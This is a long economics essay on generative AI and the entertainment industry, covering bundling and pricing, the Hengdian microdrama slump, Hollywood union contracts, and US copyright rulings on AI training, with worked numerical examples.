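Competition between bundles would normally push their prices down too. Spotify and Apple Music offer nearly the same songs, but neither can charge close to zero because both have to pay the record companies. The owners of distinct works therefore help keep bundle prices up.

### Versions, advertising and extras

A seller can earn more by offering versions at different prices, provided keen customers don't choose the cheap one. Suppose four casual viewers would each pay $9 for a service with or without ads. A fifth, keener viewer would pay $27 without ads and $12 with them. If the version with ads costs $9, the keen viewer would gain $3 by choosing it, so the ad-free version can cost at most $24. The service then takes $60 in subscriptions, compared with $45 if it charged everyone $9. It could charge the keen viewer more by making the cheap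 version more annoying, as long as the casual viewers stayed.

Netflix's three main plans now cost $8.99, $19.99 and $26.99 a month. Someone who watches 60 hours a month saves about 18 cents an hour by choosing the $8.99 plan, which has advertisements, over the $19.99 plan. Shapiro notes that advertising supplies a little over half of the world's media revenue. Since advertisers pay for attention, more titles mostly redistribute this money rather than increase it. Bain found in a 2025 survey that nearly 80% of Americans use more than one medium at once, which makes their attention to advertisements less valuable.

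Casual buyers and devoted fans still pay the same price for most films, albums and books. Shapiro's *Fan Surplus, HYBE, and the Science of Fandom* cites estimates that about a quarter of American adults account for 46% of spending on video, 79% on games and 81% on music. Free-to-play games already take advantage of such differences in spending. In 2015 only 1.5% of active users paid anything to King, the maker of *Candy Crush*, but the company took in over $2 billion, or about $270 per paying user. The Korean music company HYBE released one album by the group BTS in four collectible versions, and some fans bought all four. An unknown AI act would struggle to do the same, because people rarely collect merchandise from a singer they don't care about.

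### Charging for generation

Personalised works are harder to sell for a flat fee because each one has an inference cost. Suppose generating either show for Ana or Ben costs $4 each time. Selling the shows separately at $8 each now earns a total profit of $8, while selling both to each customer for $11 earns only $6. Bundling is less profitable once the cost passes $3, because the service then generates shows that cost more than they are worth to the customer.

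Bakos and Brynjolfsson prove that bundling always becomes worse than separate sales once the cost per work is high enough. In their examples, that threshold can be very low. If only one person in a hundred wants any given work, and those people value it at up to $1, a cost of 0.41 cents is enough. But they assume the seller pays to supply every work in the bundle, as with printed books, whereas a generation service pays only when a customer asks for something.

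When generation has a flat fee, customers pay nothing extra for another request, so they make requests that are worth less to them than the cost of computing. Suppose a plan costs $10 a month and a minute of video costs 10 cents to generate. Nine in ten subscribers generate 20 minutes each, which costs $2, and the tenth generates 500 minutes, which costs $50. The average cost per subscriber is $6.80, so the plan makes money. But if a rival offers 40 minutes for $5, the light users leave, and the first company loses $40 on every subscriber who remains.

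Companies therefore tend to sell credits or a subscription with a monthly allowance, like Suno's $10 plan for about 500 songs. Advertising could pay for personalised text, but probably not yet for personalised video. If advertising brought in 18 cents an hour, it would cover less than a tenth of the $2 hourly cost assumed earlier for a game that a model generates frame by frame. A service could cut the cost by saving popular outputs and showing them to other people, but it would then be selling ordinary titles rather than personalised ones.

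### Will most entertainment become marketing?

Shapiro forecasts that most content will stop being profitable as value moves to scarce complements, such as concerts, merchandise, fan communities and access to stars. He argues that cheap substitutes make audiences more sensitive to price, even for distinctive works. Companies that own the complements then have a reason to make content cheap or free, because a larger audience buys more of what they sell.

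A seller who also profits from tickets and T-shirts can earn more by charging less for the album. Suppose an album costs nothing to copy and would attract (10 − p) million buyers at a price of p dollars. If the seller earns only from the album, the most profitable price is $5. If each buyer also brings in $6 of profit from tickets and T-shirts, the best price falls to $2. At $10 of profit per buyer, the seller should give the album away.

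But the example assumes that the listeners a lower price attracts spend as much on complements as the keenest fans do. Someone who would listen only if the album were free is unlikely to buy a $150 ticket. In that case, cutting the price loses album revenue from fans and sells few extra tickets.

Shapiro's own examples are mixed. Taylor Swift's Eras Tour earned more than $2 billion in nearly two years, while he estimates that her recordings brought in roughly $300 million in 2024. But he accepts that the recordings are surely profitable too. The YouTuber MrBeast made a $20 million profit on chocolate in 2024, which covered only a quarter of the $80 million he lost on media.

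He also blames price sensitivity for a fall of about 40% in North American cinema attendance between 2015 and 2024. But if ticket prices barely rose in real terms, as the official index suggests, price can't explain much of the fall. More likely, fewer people wanted to go at the same price, and the obvious reasons are the pandemic and home streaming.

### Concerts, sport and franchises

Concerts fit Shapiro's argument well. *Driven By Global Growth, Live Nation Posts $10.1B In Q3 Revenue* (Lind, 2026) reports that the promoter's concert revenue rose by 20% in the third quarter of 2026, to $8.7 billion. Attendance rose by 19%, to 61 million, so Live Nation collected only about 1% more per person, though growth outside the United States may have held down the average. Live music has outgrown recorded music since 2000, so AI can't be the main cause of its growth, though Live Nation's chief executive,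 Michael Rapino, contrasts concerts with "AI-generated everything".

Sport shows that scarce content can still sell for a high price. The National Basketball Association's American media contracts, which began in 2025, are worth about $76 billion over 11 years, or roughly 2.6 times as much per year as the previous ones. Shapiro treats major sports rights as an exception to his rule because he doubts that anyone wants to watch synthetic athletes compete.

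Disney already earns most of its profit from complements. Its parks, cruises and consumer products made about $10 billion of its $17.6 billion in operating profit in the 2025 financial year. But Disney has used its films to sell toys and park tickets for decades, and those films still have to attract people.

Content still makes money. Recorded music revenue grew by 7% in 2025, and Netflix, which sells little besides video and advertising, has doubled the price of its standard plan since 2016. Shapiro's forecast was for the next five to ten years, so these figures don't refute it, but the fall in content prices that it depends on has yet to reach the largest services.

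### Why stars can earn so much

Shapiro expects the biggest stars to stay profitable. Sherwin Rosen's *The Economics of Superstars* (1981) explains why. Several mediocre performances don't add up to one outstanding one, and a recording or broadcast lets one performer serve a huge audience at little extra cost. Small differences in talent can therefore produce large differences in income.

Part of the effect comes from the value of the audience's time. Suppose an evening's entertainment takes $8 worth of someone's time, and shows of quality 8 are free. People therefore give up $1 worth of time for each unit of quality. At the same rate, a show of quality 10 is worth $10, so after the $8 of time, a ticket can sell for $2. A ticket to a show of quality 11 can sell for $3. The second show is 10% better, but its ticket sells for 50% more. If it also attracts twice as many people, it earns three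 times as much.

If AI raises the quality of free shows to 9, the two performers in this model can charge only about $0.89 and $1.78. The price of the better show falls by 41% and the price of the other by 56%. Free AI works could therefore hurt good performers more than outstanding ones.

Rosen's model assumes that audiences recognise talent. In the song-download experiment described at the start, the same middling song could succeed or fail depending on what earlier listeners chose, so some stars probably owe their position to luck.

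### Why hits can stay expensive

Like computer-generated effects, cheaper AI tools won't necessarily make the biggest productions cheaper. John Sutton's *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991) distinguishes costs that technology sets from costs that companies choose to attract customers, such as advertising or better effects. Economists call the second kind endogenous sunk costs, because they result from competition and a company can't recover them if its product fails.

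Suppose two studios compete for an audience worth R, and each wins a share equal to its share of the total spectacle on screen. If one studio buys x units of spectacle, its rival buys y and each unit costs c, the first studio's profit is

Rx/(x + y) − cx

When both studios choose the most profitable amount, each spends R/4, whatever the value of c. For an audience worth $400 million, each spends $100 million. If AI halves the cost of spectacle, both studios buy twice as much and viewers get better-looking films, but each studio still spends $100 million and gets half the audience.

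The result depends on audiences continuing to respond to more spectacle. If they stop noticing the difference, studios will spend less on spectacle, though they may bid more for stars and marketing instead. Bain advises large media companies to make their work "even more premium" as small rivals improve, which could start the kind of race Sutton describes.

Sutton used the theory to explain market concentration, the share of sales held by a few companies. Lower entry costs tend to produce many small companies if extra spending doesn't attract customers. If extra spending does attract them, the leading companies spend more as the market grows, and only a few can keep up. Entertainment has both kinds of market, so AI could lead to many tiny producers of background music while a few studios continue to dominate expensive films.

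### Who collects the money?

Like Roblox, other platforms that control discovery earn from hits without paying for most failures. Cheaper production can even increase concentration among platforms while reducing it among makers. Shapiro reports that independent artists' share of Spotify streams rose from 10% in 2017 to almost 30% in 2024, but Spotify still collected the subscription fees. Bain thinks personal AI agents may eventually choose entertainment better than any single platform, though platforms could resist by withholding the data those agents would need.

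Owners of familiar characters and music should also do well, because people can choose their works without much searching. About 60% of American listeners in Bain's survey put "artists I know" among their top three reasons for choosing music. The appeal of familiar works may help explain why Netflix tried to buy Warner Bros., which owns Batman and the *Harry Potter* films. *Netflix's competition isn't sleep anymore* (Lichtenberg, 2026) presents the proposed purchase as a defence against YouTube. Shapiro likens YouTube's supply of videos to the output of an "infinite number of monkeys". But a known character doesn't guarantee a good film, and audiences can tire of one that appears too often.

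Small new studios gain tools that only large companies could once afford, but so do their competitors. Free entry therefore leaves little profit for the average studio, even if a few do very well. Bain cites *StEvEn & Parker*, a YouTube series with 30 million weekly viewers, which experienced animators make with the help of AI. A studio with an audience of that size can sell merchandise or license its characters, and a rival with the same software can't easily take that audience away.

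AI companies collect fees from successful and unsuccessful makers alike. But if several models can make equally good clips, their owners face the same price competition as the sellers of piano music. A company could set its model apart by licensing popular voices or characters, but the rights holders could then demand a large share of the extra revenue.

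## What happens to the people who make entertainment?

When AI cuts the work each title takes, the people who make entertainment can end up with less work or more. That depends on how many extra titles buyers want at the lower price and how much of a producer's budget still pays for people.

### When cheaper titles create more work

Suppose labour is the only cost of a title, competition keeps the price equal to that cost, and AI halves the labour each title needs. The price then halves too. If the price elasticity of demand, e, is the same at every price, buyers want 2^e times as many titles, and each title takes half the work. Employment changes by a factor of

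2^e × ½ = 2^(e−1)

The table starts from 1,000 titles that take 100 hours each, or 100,000 hours in all.

| Elasticity (e) | Titles after AI | Total hours of work | Employment compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,414 | 70,700 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 2,000 | 100,000 | 1 |
| 2 | 4,000 | 200,000 | 2 |

The condition is harder to meet once a title has other costs. Suppose labour makes up half the cost, and AI leaves the other half, such as rights and marketing, unchanged. Halving the labour then lowers the price by only a quarter. With an elasticity of 2, employment falls by 11%, whereas it would double if labour were the only cost. Preventing any fall would require an elasticity of about 2.4. AI also adds the cost of computing, which takes nearly the whole budget in the cheapest Chinese microdramas. A producer can therefore spend as much in total as before but pay far less of it to people.

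For entertainment as a whole, limited leisure time keeps e low. Americans spend about 3 hours 17 minutes a day on video, games and reading. If all of it became half as expensive, they would have to spend over six and a half hours a day on it to keep its makers fully employed, assuming each title's audience stayed the same size. That is more than all their leisure time. Producers could make more titles for smaller audiences, but each title would then earn less.

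A single format has much more room to grow than entertainment as a whole. Someone who watches ten minutes of microdramas a day can double that by giving up ten minutes of television. The elasticity for one format can therefore be well above 1, but some of the new jobs replace jobs in other formats.

### The slump in Hengdian

Hengdian, a town in eastern China with the country's largest film studios, hosted 4,016 new microdrama shoots in 2025, more than three times as many as in 2024. According to studio data reported by Caixin, the number of microdrama crews filming there each week fell from nearly 60 in October 2025 to about 20 in October 2026. This is the best figure available because it compares the same month in both years. Ang exaggerates in describing the studios as empty, since crews were still filming there.

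Other figures are less consistent. *读懂横店的转身* (Zhejiang Daily, 2026) reports that microdrama starts fell by three-quarters in the first quarter of 2026, and that nearly 80% of sound stages were empty at the worst point. *AI冲击下的横店* (Liu, 2026) reports a total of 1,499 microdrama crews by the end of May and describes this as a drop of at least half. That would require about 3,000 crews by May 2025, but *Micro-dramas reshape China's film economy* (Zhao, 2026) puts the total for the first seven months of that year at just over 2,300.

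Pay fell along with the number of jobs. The table combines figures from Liu, Zhejiang Daily and CNR with figures from the state broadcaster CCTV, cited in *Out-of-work Chinese actors turn to theme parks as immersive characters* (Chen, 2026).

| Work | Before | 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| One director's day rate | 5,000–6,000 yuan | 2,000–3,000 yuan | Liu |
| Featured extra, per day | up to 600 yuan | 300 yuan | CNR |
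| Bit part with three lines | 400 yuan | 150–200 yuan | Zhejiang Daily |
| Leading actors' pay | | down more than 50% by July | Chen |
| Mid-tier actors' pay | | down more than 80% by July | Chen |

Lower rates compound the loss of income from fewer roles. Wang Yulu, an actor who mostly plays maids, told Zhejiang Daily that she used to get two or three roles a month and now waits two months for one. If all of them were three-line parts, her monthly acting income would have dropped from about 1,000 yuan to less than 100. An actor interviewed for CNN's *Quiet on set. How AI transformed China’s microdrama scene* (2026) worked seven days in June, down from about 25 a month in the spring. Many of the lost jobs were bad ones, with shifts of 18 to 20 hours and pay as low as 10 yuan an hour for extras.

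AI was not the only cause. Zhao reports that many companies depended on guaranteed payments from the platforms and closed after the payments ended. The head of DataEye's research institute told Liu that live-action microdramas were already in trouble because leading actors' fees had reached 40% to 50% of some budgets without producing more hits. Zhejiang Daily also reports an average of 22.75 crews a week at Hengdian in the first half of 2026, down by a quarter. That count is too low to include all the microdramas, so it probably covers mostly conventional film and television. If so, work also fell in a part of the industry where AI had replaced little of it, which points to a shortage of investment.

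The number of people who have lost work across China is unclear. Yicai Global's *China’s Studios Feel the Pinch as Mini-Drama Producers Pivot to AI* cites an industry estimate that microdramas directly employed about 219,000 people in 2024 and indirectly supported another 428,000 jobs. That estimate predates the 2025 boom, so comparing it with even an accurate count for 2026 would understate the fall from the peak. Hengdian's studio company has made more than 130 stages rent-free to attract crews. Some actors noticed a recovery from June, but the October figure shows that it was limited.

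### Hollywood's slump started earlier

American film and television workers have also lost a lot of work, but most of the decline came before AI could have caused it. The Writers Guild of America West counted 1,819 television writing jobs in the 2023–24 season, 42% fewer than in the season before. Writers were on strike for nearly five months of 2023, and streaming services were already ordering fewer series after years of spending heavily to win subscribers. Production has also moved to places with lower costs or bigger tax credits, taking jobs with it.

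The effects of the slump have outlasted the strike. In its summary of the 2026 contract, the WGA attributes the shortage of jobs to "industry contraction" and describes the strain on its health fund. From July 2027, a writer will have to earn $53,773 a year to qualify for health cover, up from $46,759 now.

Optimists point to visual effects. *AI and the creative industries* (Davies, Siddique and colleagues, 2025) reports that wages and employment in film rose as effects work came to rely on more productive software. Netflix funded the research, and the trend it describes mostly predates generative video. The effects business has also had large job losses. Technicolor, which owned several of the best-known effects studios, collapsed in February 2025 and blamed its finances and the aftermath of the writers' strike, not AI.

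### Writers, artists and performers elsewhere

Translators provide some of the clearest evidence of displacement. Carl Frey and Pedro Llanos-Paredes (2025) compared local job markets in the United States and found that translators' employment grew more slowly where people used Google Translate more. They estimate that there would otherwise have been about 28,000 more translating jobs by 2023. Most of those jobs would have been in business and public services, and literary translators may be less affected because novels are harder to translate than contracts.

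For illustrators and authors, much of the evidence comes from surveys. In an early 2024 survey by Britain's Society of Authors, 26% of illustrators and 36% of translators said they had already lost work to generative AI. In a 2025 University of Cambridge survey of 258 published novelists, 39% said generative AI had reduced their income. People who have lost work may be more likely to answer, and they can't always know why a client stopped hiring them. But the answers fit the fall in sales of human-made stock images and in launch revenue per human-written novel.

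The evidence on voice artists is similarly hard to interpret. By 2024, Audible was selling more than 40,000 audiobooks with synthetic narration, according to Bloomberg. Many of these books would never have earned enough to pay a human narrator, so the number of synthetic audiobooks greatly overstates the number of lost jobs. AI songs have taken little streaming income from musicians so far, because they account for a tiny share of genuine listening. Composers of background music are probably more exposed. The layoffs of game developers are also hard to attribute to AI.

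### What the American unions won

Writers approved a new contract with the studios on April 24, 2026, and actors approved theirs on June 4 (Dalton, *Actors’ union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers*, 2026). Both contracts run for four years instead of the usual three. In SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union, 91.42% of voters were in favour (SAG-AFTRA, *More AI Protections. Enhanced Scale Compensation. A Path to One Pension*, 2026), but only about 19% of eligible members voted.

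The actors' rules distinguish a digital replica, which copies a real performer, from a synthetic performer, which a model generates. The table draws on the WGA's summary and TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections*.

| Subject | Rule | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Writing with AI (kept from 2023) | AI can't count as a writer, and a studio can't require a writer to use it | how many writers a studio hires |
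| Training on scripts (new) | The studio must notify the union in writing if it licenses scripts, or the productions based on them, to train a commercial model; the union can ask for talks | whether writers get paid |
| Digital replicas | The performer must consent and receive pay | how much other work a replica replaces |
| Synthetic performers (new) | Allowed in a human role only for "significant additional value" over both a union performer and a replica of one; the producer must notify the union and bargain | what "significant" means |
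| Disputes over synthetic performers (new) | The union can seek damages above what a human would have earned | the amount |

Studios also promised to keep using union performers "overwhelmingly", but they specified no number. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Reveals Details of 4-Year Agreement With Studios, Including Merged Pension Plan* mentions further limits on digital replicas.

Observers had expected the union to propose a simpler rule, the "Tilly Tax", named after the AI-generated actress Tilly Norwood. A studio that used a synthetic performer would have paid the union whatever a member would have earned in the role, so it would have saved nothing on the actor's fee. Under the rule in the contract, the cost depends on what an arbitrator decides. Suppose a member would earn $10,000 for a role. If the studio expects a 30% chance of losing and damages of $20,000, the expected cost is $6,000, and the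 synthetic performer is still cheaper. At a 60% chance, the expected cost rises to $12,000 and the human is cheaper. The union's chief negotiator, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, is counting on this uncertainty to deter studios, along with a process that he expects to take about a month. The first few rulings will probably matter more than the contract's wording, because studios will learn from them roughly what a synthetic performer costs.

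Minimum pay rises by about 11% over four years for most writers' work, and by 12.6% for actors. These raises help people who get hired, but they also make human work more expensive while AI gets cheaper. They therefore work as intended only where the other rules prevent AI from replacing people. The contracts don't bind YouTube creators or Chinese microdrama producers, whose videos compete for the same viewers.

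In October, SAG-AFTRA's members approved two television animation contracts with the same 12.6% raise and "enhanced protections" on AI, according to Ray (2026) in *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New 4-Year TV Animation Contracts*. The contracts cover the actors who voice the characters. Most of the artists who draw the characters belong to another union, the Animation Guild, whose 2024 contract requires studios to notify and consult artists when bringing in AI but doesn't let artists refuse it.

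### Why some illustrators stopped early

AI can also change how much effort people put into the work they still have. Chen, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *Better Technology, Worse Motivation*, studied this in the experiment with 219 artists mentioned earlier. The artists had up to 150 minutes for each of two illustrations. Everyone made the first without AI. For the second, 168 could use an image generator, and the other 51 again worked without it. Each artist received 100 yuan and could win up to 10,000 more for each picture. At least five experts scored each picture, along with snapshots of the work in progress, without knowing which pictures involved AI.

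The average picture reached a score of 53 out of 100 after 15 minutes with AI and after an hour without it. Pictures made with AI hardly improved after the first hour, while those made without it kept improving until about the two-hour mark. Of the artists who used AI, 77% spent less time on their second picture than on their first, and 36% got a lower score on the second.

That 36% is weaker evidence of harm than it seems. If AI had no effect and artists didn't improve with practice, about half would score lower on their second picture by chance. Average quality rose slightly, though not by a statistically significant amount. The stronger evidence is that most of the artists whose scores fell had also stopped earlier, a pattern that differed significantly from the control group's.

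Artists with and without AI were about equally likely to stop after a given drop in their rate of improvement. Those with AI seem to have cared about quality just as much, but an extra hour of work improved their pictures less, so "worse motivation" may be the wrong description. A freelancer paid a flat fee per picture has even more reason to stop when improvement slows than someone competing for a prize.

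Access to AI saved an average of 24 minutes per picture, or at least 16% of the time. If prices also fell by 16%, illustrators would have about 8% less work in total if the price elasticity of demand were 0.5, and 19% more if it were 2. AI also made skill less important. Without it, artists who did well on the first picture tended to do well on the second (a correlation of 0.43). Among those who used AI, the correlation was 0.13, which suggests that clients would have less reason to pay extra for a skilled illustrator.

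### Who trains the next generation?

People in entertainment often learn their craft in the jobs that AI does best. In Japanese animation, beginners traditionally start by drawing the frames between senior animators' key poses. Davies and colleagues cite a studio in Nagoya where AI cut a week of this work to a few hours. The director in Hengdian whose day rate halved had started as an extra.

Suppose a studio pays a junior artist $40,000 a year for work worth $35,000. The studio is in effect spending $5,000 a year on training, which may be worth it if some juniors become excellent. If AI can do the same work for $5,000, hiring the junior costs $35,000 more than using AI. Few studios will pay that, because a rival can hire the artist once they are trained. Every studio would then prefer the others to do the training, and the shortage of experienced people would appear only years later.

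Credits matter too, because newcomers use them to get their next job. The Hengdian director told Liu that AI dramas often credit only the company, while a live-action drama credits the director even if it flops.

Unions can protect some of these jobs by contract. From 2027, the writers' deal requires more series to employ two writers during filming in addition to the showrunner, the writer who runs the series. This lets writers learn how a script becomes a programme, but it only helps those who already have a job on a series.

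AI also creates junior jobs. Caixin reports that companies in Hangzhou pay graduates about 5,000 yuan a month to generate microdramas. These jobs teach people to choose shots and fix a story quickly, but not to direct an actor or light a set.

### More people earning less?

Cheap AI tools let people who could never have raised a film budget make and sell their work. *AI opens new creative doors, raises new concerns across China's screen industry* (Li and Li, 2026) reports that the first three episodes of *The Inverse Zone*, an AI mystery series by three people born after 2000, each drew more than a million likes on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. One of its creators said small teams had little chance of making high-quality film and television before AI. In Singapore, Joel Boh spent about $6,300 on a four-minute zombie film and told Ang that film-making tools had never been so accessible.

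AI microdramas could support a fair number of people. They took in an estimated 22 billion yuan in the first five months of 2026. If a tenth of that was left for staff after platform, promotion and computing costs, it would pay about 88,000 people 5,000 yuan a month. That is far fewer than the 219,000 people the microdrama format directly employed in 2024. If a fifth was left, the number would double, so employment depends as much on the labour share as on total revenue.

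More people can earn something from creative work while fewer earn a living from it. Suppose 100 professionals make $50,000 each, and cheap tools bring in 900 newcomers without increasing total spending. If the professionals keep 60% of the income, they average $30,000 and the newcomers about $2,200. The newcomers are better off if they enjoy the work and have other jobs, but some of the professionals will have to leave the field. Something similar happened to photographers after digital cameras arrived.

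Davies and colleagues note that 60% of American jobs in 2018 were in occupations that did not exist in 1940. That is a good reason to doubt that AI will leave people permanently out of work, but the change took 78 years, which is longer than anyone's career. The new jobs may also be outside entertainment, or in a different part of it. Some Hengdian actors now play characters at theme parks, and one told Chen of the Global Times that she feels more secure there than she did on film sets. The studios also charge tourists 388 yuan to star in a short drama. On the busiest day of the October holiday they had 70 to 80 bookings, which brought in at most about 31,000 yuan, roughly a tenth of the budget of one live-action microdrama.

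## Who gains under which copyright rules?

Copyright lets creators charge more than the cost of a copy, so it largely determines who gets paid for creative work. With generative AI, courts and lawmakers have to settle who owns what a model produces and whether AI companies must pay for the works they train on.

### Works that nobody owns

If a fully AI-generated work has no copyright, anyone may copy and sell it. This matters far more to a producer who had to make many titles to find a popular one than to someone who spent $3 making a work. Suppose an AI microdrama costs $3,000 to make and 1.3% of titles become hits, the rate reported in China. A producer then spends about $230,000 on production per hit. A copier can wait to see which title succeeds and copy only that one for almost nothing. The producer's advertising also brings customers to the copier.

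The lack of copyright therefore discourages spending on selection and promotion more than it discourages generation. Audiences get cheap copies of existing hits, but producers have less reason to look for new ones. People who upload AI songs in bulk lose little, because streaming services pay them under contracts that don't depend on owning a copyright.

In the United States, a work needs a human author to qualify for copyright. A federal appeals court confirmed this in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* in March 2025, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case a year later. The Copyright Office says that prompts alone don't give a person enough control over the result to count as its author. It refused to register an image whose maker reported using at least 624 prompts. It does register works that combine AI material with human writing, editing or arrangement, but copyright covers only the human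 part.

The European Union reaches a similar result by requiring a work to be its author's own intellectual creation. In 2023, a Prague court refused to protect an image made with DALL-E, and in March 2026 the European Parliament said in a non-binding resolution that fully AI-generated content should stay unprotected. Chinese courts have been more willing to protect AI-generated work. The Beijing Internet Court protected an AI image in 2023 because its maker had chosen the prompts and settings, although later rulings have demanded evidence of that creative work. Makers of an AI microdrama who kept records of their choices would probably have a better claim in China than in the United States.

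These rules give American studios a reason to keep people involved. If a series would earn $10 million with copyright and $7 million without it, human work that secures the copyright is worth up to $3 million to the studio. A script written by a person protects the plot and dialogue even if a model renders every frame, and human editing protects the arrangement of the shots. The rules therefore help writers, directors and editors more than extras or set builders.

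### The market-dilution theory

American law allows some copying without permission as fair use. Courts weigh the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much the copier took, and the effect on the market for the work. AI companies rely mainly on purpose, arguing that a model learns patterns from a novel and doesn't sell the novel to readers. Supporters of the market-dilution theory rely on the market effect. They argue that a model trained on novels can produce thousands of competing ones, which reduces what the originals earn even if it copies no passage.

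The Copyright Office backed this theory in a May 2025 report. It concluded that some training may qualify as fair use and some may not, as EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* (2026) notes. The Office gave the example of romance novels, saying that if thousands of AI-generated ones go on sale, readers will probably buy fewer of the human-written ones used to train the model. The Office admitted that this was uncharted territory, and its reports don't bind judges.

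The following month, Judge Vince Chhabria of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California used similar reasoning in *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025). Thirteen authors had sued Meta for downloading their books from pirate libraries to train its Llama models. Chhabria wrote that such training would be illegal in most cases, because it helps create a product that can flood the market and weaken the incentive to write. He expected the damage to vary, with AI books hardly affecting sales of Agatha Christie but potentially stopping the next Agatha Christie from getting noticed.

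The authors still lost. They argued that Llama could reproduce their books, but neither side's expert could get it to produce more than 50 words from any of them. They also argued that Meta had deprived them of licence fees. Chhabria rejected this as circular, since anyone who copies without paying deprives the owner of a fee for that copying. The authors barely mentioned dilution, and Meta's expert found that the release of Llama 3 had no visible effect on their sales. Goodwin's *Northern District of California Judge Rules That Meta’s Training of AI Models* (2025) points out that Chhabria's discussion of dilution is dicta, because he didn't need the theory to decide the case. It therefore doesn't bind other courts.

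Authors who try again will need to show that the defendant's own model can write books that compete with theirs, and how many sales they lose as a result. They will also need to separate the effect of the copying from the effect of AI in general, because Chhabria compares the actual market with one in which models exist but haven't trained on copyrighted books. If AI novels reduce an author's sales by 10%, and models trained only on out-of-copyright books would have reduced them by 6%, the copying accounts for only four percentage points. Chakrabarty and colleagues present their study of AI novels as evidence on market effect, but it can't separate the two effects.

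### Is it just competition?

Two days before Chhabria's ruling, Judge William Alsup rejected the dilution theory in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a similar case in the same district. He compared training a model to teaching schoolchildren to write well, which could also lead to an explosion of competing works. Chhabria called the analogy a poor one, because one person with a model can produce countless books in a tiny fraction of the time it would otherwise take.

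The argument has since moved to New York, where newspapers, other publishers and authors are suing OpenAI and Microsoft. Outside groups filed 56 briefs, at least 44 of which discuss market dilution (Kang, 2026, *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation*). Kang's organisation, Authors Alliance, calls dilution "ordinary competition". The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argues that *Bridgerton* author Julia Quinn has no right to keep AI-assisted romances off the market, even if readers buy them instead of her books. According to the Mass Law Blog, the dilution theory has no counterpart in the copyright statute or earlier cases.

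Copyright doesn't protect a maker from new rivals. A person who reads fifty romances and writes another one owes their authors nothing. But an AI company copies the books to train its model, and the dispute is about whether those copies make the later competition relevant. Chhabria thought they did. In the earlier cases that Meta cited, companies had copied software to build competing products that did not benefit from its creative expression, whereas a model writes better novels because it trained on novels.

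Authors' losses overstate the economic case for counting market dilution against fair use, because readers can gain from the extra books even when authors lose. Fair use leaves room for such gains. Judge Chhabria counted it in Meta's favour that Llama would help people create new expression, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's case summary, *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.*

Even if courts accept the dilution theory, dilution might not fall, because Judge Chhabria expected AI companies that lost to pay for licences and carry on.

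### Rulings and settlements up to December 2026

Alsup ruled that Anthropic could train on books it had bought, but that keeping a permanent library of pirated ones was not fair use. Anthropic then settled with the authors for $1.5 billion, the largest known copyright payout in US history, according to LexisNexis. The court approved the settlement in July 2026 (Mills, 2026, *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist*). It covers roughly 480,000 books, or about $3,000 per book before legal fees.

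That $3,000 is a poor guide to the price of training data, because it compensates for piracy. Under Alsup's reasoning, if a company buys a book and scans it for training, the author earns only the royalty on that copy.

The first federal appeals court to rule on AI training found against the AI company. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026), the Third Circuit held on 29 September that Ross, a start-up, had not made fair use of summaries of court decisions from the legal database Westlaw when it used them to train a search tool that competed directly with Westlaw. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the court did fair use a disservice.

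The ruling has limited relevance to entertainment. As Jahner (2026) explained before the hearing in *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue*, Ross's tool was not generative, the copied summaries involved little creativity, and the two products competed more directly than in the cases against OpenAI and Meta. A model that writes romances doesn't replace any particular romance in the same way.

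Other cases remain open. Contreras (2026), a law professor at the University of Utah, lists *Kadrey* as heading for trial on other issues. In New York, the Copyright Alliance (2026), a group representing rights holders, argues that a market for training licences already exists and that courts should count the loss of that market as harm. Music publishers are suing Anthropic over song lyrics, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Seeks Fair-Use Ruling on Claude's Training With Song Lyrics* (2026) reports that a hearing on 21 October ended without a ruling. At another hearing, the judge called Anthropic's fair-use arguments "slippery", according to Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*. Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now* reports that a judge later dismissed the publishers' claims over more than 20,000 songs but let them amend the complaint.

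### How payment could increase displacement

If AI companies have to pay for training data, creators may earn more but sell less. *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (Luo, Manzoor and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can happen, using a model of a platform like Shutterstock that sells both contributors' pictures and images from an AI trained on them.

The model has two creators, one better than the other, and buyers' tastes are spread evenly between their styles. A picture is worth less to a buyer the further it is from their taste. The AI can match every buyer's taste exactly, but it earns nothing unless it trains on the creators' work. The platform sets one price for human pictures and another for AI pictures. Each creator receives a fixed share of their own sales and has a cost of staying on the platform. If a creator leaves, the platform can no longer use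 their work as training data.

If the platform trains on the pictures without paying, the weaker creator stays only if sales cover the cost of staying, so the platform keeps human pictures cheap enough to sell. If the platform must share AI revenue with creators who allow training, that share covers the weaker creator's cost of staying. The platform no longer needs to protect human sales, so it raises the price of human pictures and moves buyers to AI ones.

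The table shows the paper's main numerical example, scaled to 1,000 potential buyers, with a 30% share for creators. Creators' incomes are shown before subtracting the cost of staying.

| | Before AI | AI without payment | AI with payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of a human picture | $2.75 | $3.51 | $6.25 |
| Price of an AI picture | | $5.50 | $5.50 |
| Weaker creator's sales | 125 | 49 | 0 |
| Better creator's sales | 425 | 349 | 75 |
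| AI sales | | 602 | 925 |
| Weaker creator's income | $103 | $52 | $763 |
| Better creator's income | $351 | $367 | $904 |
| Platform's income after paying creators | $1,059 | $4,289 | $3,889 |
| Consumer surplus | $981 | $621 | $28 |

Paying creators eliminates the weaker creator's sales but makes both creators much better off. Buyers lose nearly all their surplus, because human pictures become expensive and the platform charges buyers the full amount an AI picture is worth to them. As AI improves, unpaid creators' sales stay the same, while paid creators' sales fall until all buyers choose AI pictures.

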